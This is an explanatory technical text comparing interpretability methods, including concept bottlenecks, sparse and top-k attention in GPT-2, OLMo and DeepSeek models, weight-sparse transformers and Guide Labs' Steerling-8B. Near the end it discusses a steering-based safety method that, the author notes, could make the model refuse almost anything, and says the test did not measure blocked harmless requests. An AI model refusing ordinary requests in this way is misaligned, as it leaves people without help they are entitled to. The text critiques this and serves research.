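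Marcou and colleagues tested the model on full and shortened concept lists, including the 22 bird concepts and 9 of the 85 animal concepts, usually with 20 residual values. They report that the model predicted labels more accurately than competing concept models when the list was incomplete, and that corrections remained effective.

The update follows the relationship the model has learned, which may not be the one a correction requires. On a smudged X-ray, a correction to the bone-spur concept is evidence that the predictor was misled, so the update could make the model more confident about the smudge and leave the double reversal in place. Training includes the intervention loss but doesn't penalize harmful intermediate steps, so the partial corrections that Verghese and colleagues studied would need a separate test here.

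The residual values also have no names. Each is a yes or a no, but 20 of them are more than enough to encode a bird's species. An inspector can see that correcting "black wings" changed residual value 14, but not what value 14 stands for.

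## Sparse attention in language models

A language model processes text in layers, and from the second layer on, attention selects among internal values instead of words. Each internal value belongs to one word's position but may already contain information about many other words, so a list of the selected positions is not the same as a list of the words that influenced the output.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how far the two differ. They trained transformers and recurrent networks to classify film reviews and newsgroup posts, using either softmax or sparsemax for attention over the internal values. They then estimated how strongly each word influenced each internal value, by computing how much a tiny change to the word would change the value. Their measure of spread is 0 if a single word has all the influence and 1 if every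 word has the same influence. The averages for the transformers were:

| Attention | IMDb film reviews | Newsgroup posts | SST film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a 100-word text, a spread of 0.46 corresponds to about 8 words with equal influence, and 0.72 to about 28. So even if sparsemax selects a single position, that position can depend on many words. Attention weights also matched the influence of internal values on the label much better than they matched the influence of words. On IMDb, the match with words got worse as attention became sparser.

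Meister and colleagues also conclude that sparser attention spreads influence over more words, but their evidence for this is unclear. They report correlations of −0.41 to −0.94 between this spread and λ, a setting they define so that higher values make attention sparser. Taken as printed, these correlations mean that sparser attention reduced the spread. The stronger part of their negative result is that the spread stayed high at every value of λ.

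Treviso and Martins had found more favourable results with their reader test, in which a simple classifier tries to recover a model's output from a few selected words. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the classifier succeeded 78.7% of the time with softmax and 82.9% with sparsemax. On news topics, softmax did slightly better (97.6% against 95.9%). These rates come from different trained models, so they aren't strictly comparable. The test also doesn't measure whether the model relied only on the selected words, because a word can be a good clue to the output even if the model used others too.

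### A selected word that contains its neighbours

Suppose that a model classifies the three-word review "not very good", and that each position holds one number for negation and one for praise. In an early layer, each position adds half of the other positions' numbers to its own:

| Word | Negation, praise at the start | Negation, praise after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| not | 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 |
| very | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
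| good | 0, 1 | 0.5, 1 |

The last layer uses hard attention and selects only "good". The model then computes praise minus three times negation, which gives 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, and correctly labels the review negative. An inspector sees that the model selected "good" and answered "negative". If the first word changes from "not" to "so", the model still selects only "good", but the score rises to 1 and the label becomes positive.

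The proof that an excluded distractor can't change the output doesn't apply here, because it holds only if the content of the selected position stays the same. Select-then-predict models avoid this problem because their predictor receives only the selected words themselves.

Training can also move information between positions. Meister and colleagues showed this by repeating two earlier experiments. Accuracy dropped sharply when they made a trained model's attention weights as different as possible and changed nothing else, but it hardly dropped when they trained a new model to use very different weights. The new model had probably learned to put the information in the positions its attention favoured. An attention map therefore depends partly on where a particular training run stored information.

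### Closing links in every layer

One response is to restrict the mixing too, by making attention sparse in every layer. Draye and colleagues do this with their yes/no gates, starting from a finished language model. Attention already computes a query qᵢ for the word that receives information and a key kⱼ for the word that sends it. The gate uses the same two lists of numbers:

probability that the link from j to i is open = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

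what word i receives = sum over j of gateᵢⱼ × softmax weightᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and vⱼ is the content that word j sends. Training then solves a problem with a limit:

minimise the expected number of open links in all layers, subject to: prediction loss ≤ limit

The prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. To enforce the limit, training minimises

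expected open links + λ × (loss − limit)

and adjusts λ (unrelated to the λ of Meister and colleagues) as it goes. While the loss is below the limit, λ falls, so closing links counts for more. If the loss exceeds the limit, λ rises and the model can reopen links. Nobody has to choose the number of links in advance. Draye and colleagues also found that training was more stable with an extra term that keeps the predictions close to those of the original model.

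They applied the method to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and to the larger OLMo-7B:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the limits. A loss increase of 0.02 means that the typical probability given to the correct next token falls by about 2%, and an increase of 0.04 means about 4%. These drops are small, and the sparse OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

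OLMo-7B keeps far more links per token than GPT-2, although the percentages make them look equally sparse. In a 64-token text, a head that attends only to the current and earlier tokens has 2,080 possible links, and 0.22% of them is about 5. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so about 660 links stay open, or 10 per token. In a 512-token text, each of OLMo-7B's 1,024 heads has 131,328 possible links. Leaving 0.44% of them open gives about 590,000 links, or roughly 1,150 per token. Nobody could read a diagram of that many links in full, so an inspector has to look for the part that matters to a given task.

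Top-k attention could not have made GPT-2 this sparse, because even with k = 1, every head would keep one link per token. In a 64-token text, that is 64 links per head, whereas the gates leave about 5.

### Smaller circuits for simple tasks

A circuit is a small set of model components that suffices to reproduce a given behaviour. Draye and colleagues used activation patching, which compares two almost identical prompts, to look for circuits. For example, after "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", a model should prefer 64 or more as the next two digits. The altered prompt changes 1363 to 1301, so lower numbers are also acceptable.

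The researchers replaced the values of one component at a time with those from the altered prompt and ranked the components by how much the model's preference changed. They then froze all but the highest-ranked components and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the preference.

The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to continue a repeated string of letters, while the original needed 61. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links, so the often-quoted hundredfold reduction is the best case for links.

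A more detailed analysis of GPT-2 traced how features affect one another. Features are patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five attention heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Computing each graph of these effects took minutes instead of hours, because closed links have no effect to calculate. The method replaces part of the model with an approximation, so it doesn't describe the sparse model exactly.

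The circuits in the sparse model were mostly new. Of the heads that mattered most on two tasks, only 40% to 50% were the same in the sparse and original GPT-2. Individual links overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues expected this because they aimed to reorganise the computation. But it means that nobody can audit an original model by reading its sparse version, so an organisation that wants the audit would have to deploy the sparse model.

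### Where the work may have gone

A model with fewer attention links may do more computation elsewhere, most obviously in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention has moved information between positions. Draye and colleagues trained these layers along with the attention, but their circuit sizes count only heads and links. The feed-forward layers could therefore have become harder to understand while the attention became easier. Comparing complete circuits, including feed-forward neurons, would show whether this happened.

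The links that stay open can also carry more information. A GPT-2 head sends 64 numbers over each link, or 1,024 bits at 16 bits per number. Identifying one token from GPT-2's vocabulary takes about 15.6 bits, so a single link could in theory carry the identities of 65 tokens, more than the whole 64-token text contains. Real links surely carry far less, but the training objective penalizes each open link equally, however much it carries. An open link also shows only where information came from, while a concept layer would name the information.

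A closed link doesn't remove a word completely either. In the formula, softmax computes its weights over all words before the gates close some of them, so a blocked word still affects the weights of the others. Here is an invented case with one open and one closed link. The gate uses q · k as it is, while softmax first divides it by 8 in GPT-2:

| | q · k | Chance that the gate is open | exp(q · k / 8) |
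|---|---|---|---|
| Open word | 8 | 99.97% | 2.72 |
| Blocked word | −8 | 0.03% | 0.37 |

The open word gets a weight of 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.37) = 0.88. If the blocked word changes so that its product falls to −40, its last entry drops to almost zero and the open word's weight rises to nearly 1. The blocked word therefore changes the output even though its gate stays closed. Computing softmax over only the open links would prevent this.

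*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an earlier case of information returning after a restriction. Softmax linear units made the neurons in a layer compete, so that a strongly active neuron would suppress the others and represent a single concept. This produced more neurons with a clear meaning, but the suppressed neurons still held weak mixtures of many features, which a later normalisation step amplified.

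However, some of the closed links probably carried no useful information. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with no relevant information to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere, and many heads put it on the first token. Gated weights don't have to add up to one, so such a head can close all its links. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token stays high through the later layers, whereas in the sparse version it falls to about zero from the sixth layer on. Removing these unused links still makes the model easier to inspect.

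### Counting indirect routes

Sparse post-training adapts a method from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024). SPARTAN is a world model, a model that predicts how a scene will change, built as a transformer that treats each object in the scene as a token. Two billiard balls need a link when they are about to collide but not when they are far apart, so the gates on these links have to depend on the current scene.

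SPARTAN also counts indirect routes. Suppose that in the first layer "very" receives information from "not", and in the second layer "good" receives information from "very". No layer has a link from "not" to "good", but the information can still get there. With A₁ and A₂ for the tables of open links in the two layers, and I for the fact that each position keeps its own value, the number of routes between every pair is

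paths = (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I)

The entry from "not" to "good" is 1. SPARTAN's training penalises the total number of paths, whereas Draye and colleagues penalise only the links within each layer. The difference matters in a deep model because a few links per layer can create many paths. In the sparse GPT-2, with a text of only 64 tokens, each token has on average about 0.86 open links per layer. If these were spread evenly, about (1 + 0.86)¹² ≈ 1,700 paths would lead to each token's final value. Real links are less evenly spread, and many paths start from the same word, but a word with no direct link to the output could still easily influence it.

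Lei and colleagues compared SPARTAN with an ordinary transformer on a version of Pong, on CREATE (a physics simulation with balls, ladders and cannons) and on recorded traffic. They also counted how many links differed from the true ones, or from human judgements in the case of traffic:

| Domain | Prediction error, SPARTAN | Prediction error, ordinary | Wrong links, SPARTAN | Wrong links, ordinary |
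|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 1.51 | 6.37 |
| CREATE | 246.6 | 265.5 | 1.17 | 6.29 |
| Traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | 6.84 | 10.6 |

The ordinary transformer has no yes/no links, so the researchers treated every weight above a threshold as a link. They chose the threshold that gave it the best score, so a poor choice of threshold is unlikely to explain its many wrong links. Sparsity did not make the predictions noticeably worse in any of the three domains.

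The researchers then removed objects that should not affect the prediction and measured how much the error changed. SPARTAN's error changed much less than the ordinary transformer's. In the traffic experiments, its change was also smaller than those earlier research had reported for other models, which were 22% for one trained on specially varied data and 25% to 38% for a range of others. In Pong, a model with one fixed set of links was also robust, because the true links hardly vary there. In CREATE, where they do vary, SPARTAN was the most robust.

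This is some of the best evidence that closing attention links protects against distractors, because the two transformers are otherwise similar. But the scenes contain only a modest number of objects, and Lei and colleagues supplied the correct outline of each one in both simulations. A language model has to infer which of thousands of tokens belong together.

SPARTAN also adapted well when the rules of a simulation changed, such as when gravity became stronger. After five example sequences, it had the lowest error of the models tested, including on combinations of changes that had not occurred in training. Sparsity may not be the only cause, since the researchers adapted SPARTAN by adjusting a single token that represents the change, but retrained the ordinary transformer's weights. Lei and colleagues expect the method to have trouble with completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports.

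### Limiting weights instead of links

A model's weights are the learned numbers that connect its parts, and they are the same for every text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few inputs and outputs, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

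Researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was frozen at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those found in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

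The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full. One neuron detects that a token is an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the text, where the model closes the string with the matching mark.

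Gao and colleagues showed that each of their circuits was both sufficient and necessary for its task. The model still did the task when they froze everything outside the circuit, and its performance fell sharply when they removed only the circuit. Draye and colleagues tested only whether the components they retained were sufficient.

The best evidence that researchers had understood a circuit is that they could use it to predict the model's mistakes. One model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by detecting opening brackets and averaging this signal over all the tokens so far. A strict hard-attention head can't compute such an average. Gao and colleagues reasoned that unmatched brackets in an earlier code comment would raise the average and make the model treat a simple list as nested. When they added such a comment, the model wrongly closed the list with two brackets.

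A long list should have the opposite effect, because two opening brackets average 0.1 among 20 tokens but only 0.01 among 200. The sparse model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed, so inspecting the sparse model had revealed a weakness in models that nobody could read directly.

These successes come from favourable cases, though. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each one by hand took about a day. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The corresponding components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts that the published description leaves out have another 1,217. Some signals also carry information in their strength, as soft concepts do, and not only in whether they are on.

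The cost in capability is much higher than for sparse attention:

| | Sparse post-training | Weight-sparse training |
|---|---|---|
| What is mostly zero | Attention links, which vary with the text | Weights, which are the same for every text |
| Starting point | A finished model | A new model |
| Largest scale | 7 billion parameters | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Reduction in circuit size | 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads, 5.4 to 97 times fewer links | About 16 times fewer connections between neurons |
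| Main cost | Loss 0.02 to 0.04 higher | 100 to 1,000 times more computation for the same ability |

The reductions of 97 and 16 count different things, so they can't be compared directly. At a fixed total size, setting more of a model's weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Gao and colleagues still consider it infeasible to train leading models this way, and they had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

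Researchers have also started training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate the internal values of one into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. If this works for harder tasks, an inspector could use a sparse model to study an ordinary one, something sparse post-training doesn't allow.

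### Selection for speed in deployed models

Large companies already use top-k attention in widely used language models, but to save computation. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a 2025 report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes it, a small scoring network called the lightning indexer chooses the tokens first. For the current token t and an earlier token s, the score is

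I(t, s) = sum over indexer heads j of w(t, j) × max(0, q(t, j) · k(s))

The indexer has its own queries q and keys k, separate from those of the main attention. If two heads with weights 0.5 and 1 have products of 3 and −2, the negative product counts as 0, so the score is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 1.5. The main attention then applies only to the highest-scoring tokens. According to *IndexCache* (2026), the model keeps 2,048 tokens, which is 1.6% of a text with 128,000 tokens.

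DeepSeek introduces the selection in stages to avoid breaking the finished model. According to *IndexCache*, the indexer first learns to imitate the model's full attention while everything else stays fixed. Training then turns on the selection and adjusts the whole model to it. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lists GLM-5 and two later versions, from another Chinese company, among the models that use the method.

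The indexer still scores every earlier token, so a distractor anywhere in the text can score high enough to be selected. Some newer systems search the scores approximately to save more time. *AttentionIndex* (2026) measures such methods by recall, the share of the true top k that they find. When recall is below 100%, an inspector also has to consider that a relevant token may be missing because the search failed to find it.

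*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combined two kinds of attention. Some layers merge neighbouring tokens into compressed entries and select the best entries. Others compress the text much more heavily and read all of it with soft attention. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the smaller model, V4-Flash, has 21 layers that select 512 entries and 20 that read a version compressed 128 to 1. A distractor that the selecting layers leave out can therefore still reach the output through the other 20 layers, which act as a side channel.

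In September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, whose technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), calls the new design Compressed Sparse Attention 2. It replaces the combination used in V4. A Chinese news article, 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！全新架构非对称Transformer，Engram用上了*, describes three kinds of layer:

- "Full" layers create their own compressed entries and select among them.
- "Reindex" layers reuse existing entries but make a new selection.
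- "Reuse" layers take over both the entries and the selection from an earlier layer.

Every layer also reads the most recent tokens. In the second half of the model, the first "Full" layer scans the whole text and makes a shortlist of fixed size, and later "Reindex" layers can select only from that shortlist. This is closer to a single bottleneck than the earlier versions were, because one shortlist limits several layers. But the entries in the second half come from the model's twentieth layer, and by then each one may contain information from many other tokens, as "good" contained information from "not" in the three-word review.

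### Does selection lower the quality?

Comparisons between DeepSeek's models don't show how much selecting tokens reduces quality. The base version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks, but both models select tokens, and V4 also changed the training method and other parts of the design. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash does better than the larger V4-Pro, after changes to architecture and training. These results do show that very capable models can use hard selection. V3.2 and its predecessor V3.1-Terminus are a better pair for measuring the effect on quality, since sparse attention is the only difference in architecture, though V3.2 also had additional training.

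For texts of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for stored tokens.

This kind of sparsity gives an inspector little useful information. Each selecting layer chooses hundreds or thousands of entries for every new token. *Multi-layer Indexer* reports that neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets. This overlap shortens the combined list, but the list still doesn't show what the model did with the entries.

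### Irrelevant text in long inputs

In a long text, softmax gives the irrelevant tokens a lot of weight in total, even if each gets very little. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0. The weight on the relevant token is then:

| Irrelevant tokens | Softmax | Softmax over the top 2,048 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 6.8% | 100% |
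| 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 6.8% | 100% |

Top-k selection keeps the relevant token's weight above a minimum, and sparsemax ignores the irrelevant tokens however many there are. Entmax, a family of functions between softmax and sparsemax, can also ignore them. 1.5-entmax, the version that Treviso and Martins tested, also gives 100% in all three rows. The calculation favours sparse attention because it keeps the scores fixed, whereas a softmax model can learn to give relevant tokens much higher scores.

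The advantage disappears when irrelevant text resembles the answer. If one of the 100 irrelevant tokens has a score of 6, sparsemax gives it all the weight and the relevant token none. Softmax would leave the relevant token with about 23%, which later layers might still use. The same weakness appeared in the hotel reviews, where a selector picked "clean" from a sentence about a car.

Draye and colleagues ran a small test with longer texts. They trained a dense and a sparse version of Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on the same data with texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its links. Both then had to find a single piece of information hidden in a long text:

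| Task | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack (find a planted fact) | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Passkey retrieval (find a planted code) | 92.5% | 92.2% |

Closing more than 99% of the attention links neither helped nor hurt. The comparison is fair because both versions had the same starting point and training data, but Draye and colleagues call it preliminary. It is also an easy test of resistance to distractors, because a planted code looks nothing like the surrounding text.

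A harder test would place several similar codes in the text and ask for one particular person's code. If the sparse version gave fewer wrong codes and its links to the other codes were closed, this would support the claim that sparse attention keeps distractors out. If those links were closed but the other codes still changed the answer, the information would have arrived indirectly, and an inspector could look for the route by counting paths as SPARTAN does.

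## Language models with a concept layer

A concept layer is meant to name the information a model uses. It is harder to build for a language model than for a model that works with bird photographs, because no list of 112 attributes can determine the next word of an arbitrary text. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and about 33,000 labelled concepts. Two other components carry what those concepts leave out, so how useful the labels are to an inspector depends on how much of each prediction goes through the labelled concepts.

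### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs automated the labelling of its training set, which had 11 billion passages and was too large to label by hand (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). An existing language model first attached short tags to 44 million passages. Guide Labs grouped the resulting 500 million tags into about 33,000 concepts, then trained a smaller model to label the whole training set. Some concepts describe content, such as methods of genetic alteration, and others describe tone, such as "analytical".

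A label means that the concept occurs somewhere in a passage, without saying at which word. Training therefore compares the label with the chance that the concept occurs at least once:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the model's score for the concept at the first token, and so on. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for three tokens give 0.78. The model can match the label by assigning the concept to any token in the passage, including a wrong one.

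### Three parts that add up to a prediction

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in, in any order, before moving on to the next block. For each masked position, the finished model does the following:

1. The transformer computes a hidden state h, a long list of numbers that summarises the position and its context.
2. A small network gives every labelled concept a score between 0 and 1. Each concept has its own learned list of numbers, called an embedding. The model multiplies the embeddings of the 32 highest-scoring concepts by their scores and adds them up, which gives k̂.
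3. Another small network does the same for about 101,000 unlabelled concepts and keeps 128 of them, which gives û.
4. The residual ε is whatever is left: ε = h − k̂ − û.
5. The sum k̂ + û + ε goes to the output layer, which computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

The model learns the unlabelled concepts during training without anyone choosing them in advance, and people can only try to name them afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports some that are easy to recognise, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters.

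### Why an exact sum explains little by itself

The output layer is linear, so the logit of a token y splits into three terms, with W_y for the output layer's weights for that token:

logit of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that this involves no approximation, unlike methods that try to explain an ordinary model after training. But the sum would be exact whatever the concepts were, because the definition of ε guarantees it:

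k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

Suppose that the logit of "bank" is 6. These invented cases all account for it exactly:

| Concepts | Labelled | Unlabelled | Residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Random | −4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With the residual ε in place, the concept layer removes nothing from the hidden state, so it acts as a bottleneck only to the extent that training makes ε unimportant. To do this, Guide Labs randomly drops some of ε during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model can't depend on it. Guide Labs also trains û to match whatever the labelled concepts leave out.

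A small residual still wouldn't make the other parts understandable, because labelled concepts can leak. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a value named "sports" also carries information about gender. To check the names, they had a language model rate how well each one matched the words that the concept's embedding favours, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. (Guide Labs also tested the names on people.)

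To save memory, Guide Labs compressed the 101,000 unlabelled embeddings into a space of 256 dimensions. Quite different combinations of concepts can therefore give almost the same û, so a list of the active concepts may be only one of several possible descriptions.

Training penalises overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts, but the penalty detects only linear relationships. By this measure, overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in a later stage of training on a smaller set of texts, then rose to 2.86 when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. The version people would use as an assistant therefore has the most measured overlap.

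### What the 88% figure measures

Madsen and colleagues summarise the role of the concepts with a measure called concept contribution, which uses the sizes of the three terms and ignores their signs:

concept contribution = (|labelled| + |unlabelled|) / (|labelled| + |unlabelled| + |residual|)

For the well-trained case above, this is 5/6, or 83%. For Steerling-8B it was 85.1% after the main training run, 87.6% for the finished base model and 89.3% after instruction training. The residual's share of the base model's predictions is therefore 12.4%.

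The measure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show what share of a prediction goes through labelled ones. A model that relied almost entirely on unlabelled concepts could also score 88%. Reporting the three shares separately would be simple and much more informative.

A small residual share can also decide the output. If a token's two concept terms are +10 and −9 and its residual term is +2, its logit is 3 and the concept contribution, measured by absolute values, is 90%. Without the residual, the logit would be 1. If the best alternative has a logit of 2, the residual determines which token the model chooses.

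### The price of closing the side channel

Guide Labs tested the effect of removing the residual, ε, by training a smaller model with and without it. The transformer had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 20 or 30 billion tokens (the paper gives both figures), compared with 1.35 trillion tokens for Steerling-8B.

| | With residual | Without residual |
|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | about 80% | 100% by construction |
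| Loss on new text | lower throughout | higher from the start, never recovers |
| HellaSwag | about 36% correct | about 31% correct |

In HellaSwag, a model chooses which of four endings best continues a short description, so guessing gets 25%. Removing the residual reduced the model's lead over guessing by nearly half. The model also did worse on a measure based on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual, partly because they didn't know how this loss in performance would change in larger models.

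The two versions differ only in the side channel, so comparing them shows how much capability is lost by closing it more directly than most experiments do. But the bottleneck was fairly loose even without ε, because the model still had all its unlabelled concepts. A model restricted to named concepts would probably lose much more.

Part of the loss may also come from how the model is trained. In Guide Labs' design, gradients from the token-prediction error don't flow back to the transformer through the predicted û. The residual therefore carries gradients back to the transformer as well as information forward. If a different training method gave the gradients another path, the loss from closing the residual might be smaller.

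This could help explain why removing the residual from a finished model seems to do less harm. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that doing so had "only a small effect" on several benchmarks. By then the transformer had already learned with the residual's help, and the random dropping had prepared the rest of the model to work without it. Multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss a loss of quality that would show up when the model predicts ordinary text.

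In an earlier paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a sum of labelled and unlabelled concepts with no residual. They called interpretability a "fixed tax" and reported that models with and without the concept layer had almost the same learning curves. This result is hard to reconcile with the later experiment, although the later version also compressed the unlabelled concepts, which may have made the residual more necessary.

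### Does the cost grow with scale?

To find out, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without the concept layer, across three orders of magnitude of compute. Some were diffusion models and others were ordinary models that predict one token after another. For each type, they fitted a curve of the form

lowest loss for a given amount of compute C = a × C^b

An exponent b that was closer to zero with the concept layer would mean that the layer's cost grows with scale. The opposite happened:

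| Type of model | b without concepts | b with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| One token after another | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss of the diffusion models by about 11% without concepts and 15% with them. Madsen and colleagues explain that the list of concepts has a fixed size, so its overhead is proportionally largest in the smallest models. The concept layer makes up about 89% of all parameters when the transformer has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. As this relative overhead shrinks, the models appear to improve unusually fast, so the larger gain doesn't mean that concept models will eventually overtake ordinary ones.

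They conclude that the concept layer causes a small loss in performance that stays fixed as models scale. The data support this for the design they tested, which includes the residual. The residual carries the hidden state unchanged to the output layer, so a small loss is expected. Ismail and colleagues had earlier fitted such curves at three model sizes for their design without a residual, and found them essentially parallel with and without the concept layer. But they saw only a small loss at every size, so their curves don't show whether the larger loss measured at 1.5 billion parameters would grow or shrink with scale.

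Concept contribution also rose with compute. A curve fitted to the small models predicted 91.5% for Steerling-8B, but the actual figure was 87.6%. The same method predicted a loss of 2.61, compared with a measured loss of 2.72.

For the full-sized model, Guide Labs compared benchmark scores with those of other developers' open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The averages cover seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

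| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The Steerling-8B base model scores about 11% below the average of its peers, which fits Guide Labs' statement that it is within roughly 10%. That average includes two models from 2023, the only ones Steerling-8B outscores. LLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size, scores 10 points higher. After instruction training, Steerling-8B scores about 26% below its peers' average.

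These gaps can't be attributed to the concept layer, because the models also differ in training data and compute. Madsen and colleagues found that their first training run used too little mathematics and code and masked too much of the text. An otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer would allow a much clearer comparison.

### Steering needed training of its own

If a prediction depends on a concept, changing that concept should change the text. To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's embedding to the hidden states in the later layers of the transformer. This worked poorly at first. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts Guide Labs tried never became active, however strongly it added their embeddings. The accounting was already exact at that point, so exact accounting doesn't guarantee control.

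Madsen and colleagues attribute the failure to training, since the model had never encountered such additions. They repaired it with about 400 million tokens on which each concept's label was attached to the particular tokens that express it. While adding a concept's embedding at those tokens, they trained the concept's score to rise and the model to favour words typical of the concept. A language model then rated the steered texts from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept was present and for the quality of the writing:

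| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before the repair | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt, before the repair | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the repair | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the repair | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than a prompt did but produced worse writing, so the combined scores were almost the same. The repair coincided with another 150 billion tokens of general training, which probably explains some of the improvement. A smaller experiment isolated the steering lessons, which raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19 with little change in benchmark results.

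Subtracting a concept's contribution can also make unrelated words more likely, because the concept's embedding raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept of academic and commercial publishing, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only the positive contributions.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a safety test with prompts about subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Without intervention, 80% of the prompts led to harmful answers. Suppressing harmful concepts and steering towards refusals reduced this to 29%, a better result than Guide Labs got by training a LLaMA model on 10,000 corrective examples.

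One method replaces a prompt's concept scores with those of the sentence "I cannot help with that". This could make the model refuse almost anything. The test counted only harmful answers, so it doesn't measure how many harmless requests the method would also block. The comparison with LLaMA also involves a different base model.

### An outside test of the released model

All of these measurements come from the developer. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The steering results are evidence against the strongest version of this objection, but they don't show how much the model relies on its labelled concepts when nobody intervenes.

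Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) tested the released Steerling-8B in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. Their team and Steerling-8B's aren't completely separate, since members of each commented on the other's draft. They measured whether tiny changes inside the model that affect its prediction also affect some concept. The score is 0 if all such changes do and 1 if none do. Steerling-8B scored below 0.1 with the 500 highest-scoring labelled concepts. The written reasoning of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, scored above 0.8 when treated as the explanation.

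About 1.5% of the labelled concepts account for nearly all of the dependence the test measures. That is still far more concepts than a person could read for every token. It is also many more than the 32 the finished model is supposed to use for each token, perhaps because the test covered several tokens or ran without that limit.

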